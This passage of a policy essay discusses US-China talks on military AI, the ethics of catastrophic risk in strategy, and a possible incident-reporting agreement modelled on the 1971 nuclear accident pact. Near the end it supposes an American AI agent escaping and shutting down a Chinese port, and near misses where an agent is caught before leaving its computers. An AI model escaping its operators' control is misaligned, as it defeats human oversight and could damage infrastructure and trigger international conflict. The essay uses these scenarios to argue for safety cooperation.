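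The leaders could in principle have put it in writing. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint "Declaration Toward Peace" at the same gathering, which analysts called vague, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Xi may have preferred not to put military AI in writing, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound like an agreement.

Even on Bessent's account, the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval were enough, an army could comply while its software chose hundreds of targets.

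*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, says China and the United States had confirmed the November session for the 27th, within the framework of their trade talks. Three days before the session, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming and proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December, no public account of a meeting on the 27th had appeared, nor had a joint text, a list of reportable incidents or a date for the next round.

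It remains unconfirmed whether the exchange took place. Either government could argue that the 19 November conversation in Shenzhen counted, since both had promised only an "exchange" and the date met both deadlines. But the summit covered many subjects, which makes it a poor substitute for a session on AI.

### What leaders owe their citizens and everyone else

A president negotiating such a text has a duty to protect his own citizens and, on most moral views, a duty not to cause a disaster for anyone else. Cibralic calls this the strategist's dilemma. Following Nagel, she thinks both duties are legitimate and that reasoning cannot remove the tension between them. In her view, the risk of catastrophic and irreversible harm should limit which strategies are permissible, and leaders may favour their own citizens only within that limit, rather than balancing one duty against the other.

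Suppose one strategy is worth 100 to Americans but carries a 3% chance of a worldwide catastrophe, and another is worth 60 and carries a 0.5% chance. A president who balances American gains against the risk of catastrophe might choose the first if the extra 40 seems valuable enough, but a 1% limit rules it out however much Americans would gain. If a third strategy also carries a 0.5% chance but is worth only 50 to Americans, the president may still prefer the second for purely national reasons.

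The 1% limit is useful only if the risk estimate is accurate. An adviser who favours the first strategy has an incentive to put its risk at 0.9%, and nobody can prove the figure wrong in advance. Also, if China's programme already creates a 2% risk whatever the United States does, every American strategy exceeds the limit, and the president needs another rule, such as choosing the strategy that adds the least risk.

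A more political reply to the dilemma is that leaders may not need a duty to everyone to sign a useful joint text, because a worldwide catastrophe would kill their own citizens too. A 3% chance that everyone dies means about 10 million expected deaths among 340 million Americans. A president who cared only about Americans would still give up a lot to avoid that, and so would a Chinese leader who cared only about China's 1.4 billion people.

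I think this reply is right, but it supports less restraint than Cibralic wants. Across all 8.2 billion people, the same 3% means almost 250 million expected deaths, about 24 times as many as the president counts. He would therefore accept risks that someone who counted everyone would refuse. He would also have no reason to prevent a disaster confined to countries outside the agreement. And the reply only works if he believes in the danger, which the two governments may not believe in to the same degree.

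### Where a narrow text might start

American and Chinese interests conflict over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

The two governments also differ on rules. Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi called in October for "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. Slowing development doesn't look promising either. After Altman and Amodei published their essays of 30 November, prominent Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected slowing down. DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar,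 OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, as saying that development matters above all else.

But another speaker, Gong Ke, compared AI to civil aviation, where safety standards and compulsory incident reports haven't stopped progress. Bessent also wants prompt warnings of incidents. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials see a further benefit for Washington, because safety talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could say less in the talks for the same reason.

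Incident reporting therefore seems the most likely subject for a narrow text. The United States and the Soviet Union set a nuclear precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The details of an AI equivalent are still missing. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says negotiators would have to settle which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. It adds that the two sides first need a shared definition of a major risk.

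Governments would have good reason to report some incidents even without a penalty. Suppose an American AI agent escapes and shuts down a Chinese port. If Washington says nothing, there is a 10% chance that Beijing mistakes the accident for an attack and retaliates, doing 100 units of harm to the United States. A prompt warning cuts the chance to 2% but causes embarrassment equal to 5 units of harm. Washington warns Beijing because this reduces the expected harm from retaliation by 8 units, more than the harm from embarrassment.

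If engineers catch the agent before it leaves American computers, Beijing has nothing to misunderstand and Washington loses nothing by staying silent. Yet Chinese engineers could learn the most from such near misses about how to keep an agent from escaping their own computers. An agreed duty to report would change what governments do in these cases.

Beijing would also have to believe the warning. A government that had ordered an attack on the port would call it an accident too, so the claim alone proves little. The warning would be more convincing if it arrived before the port's operators had noticed anything wrong, along with records of the agent's actions that Chinese engineers could check. Someone in Beijing would have to answer the call as well. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused the US defense secretary's request for a phone call with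 his Chinese counterpart.
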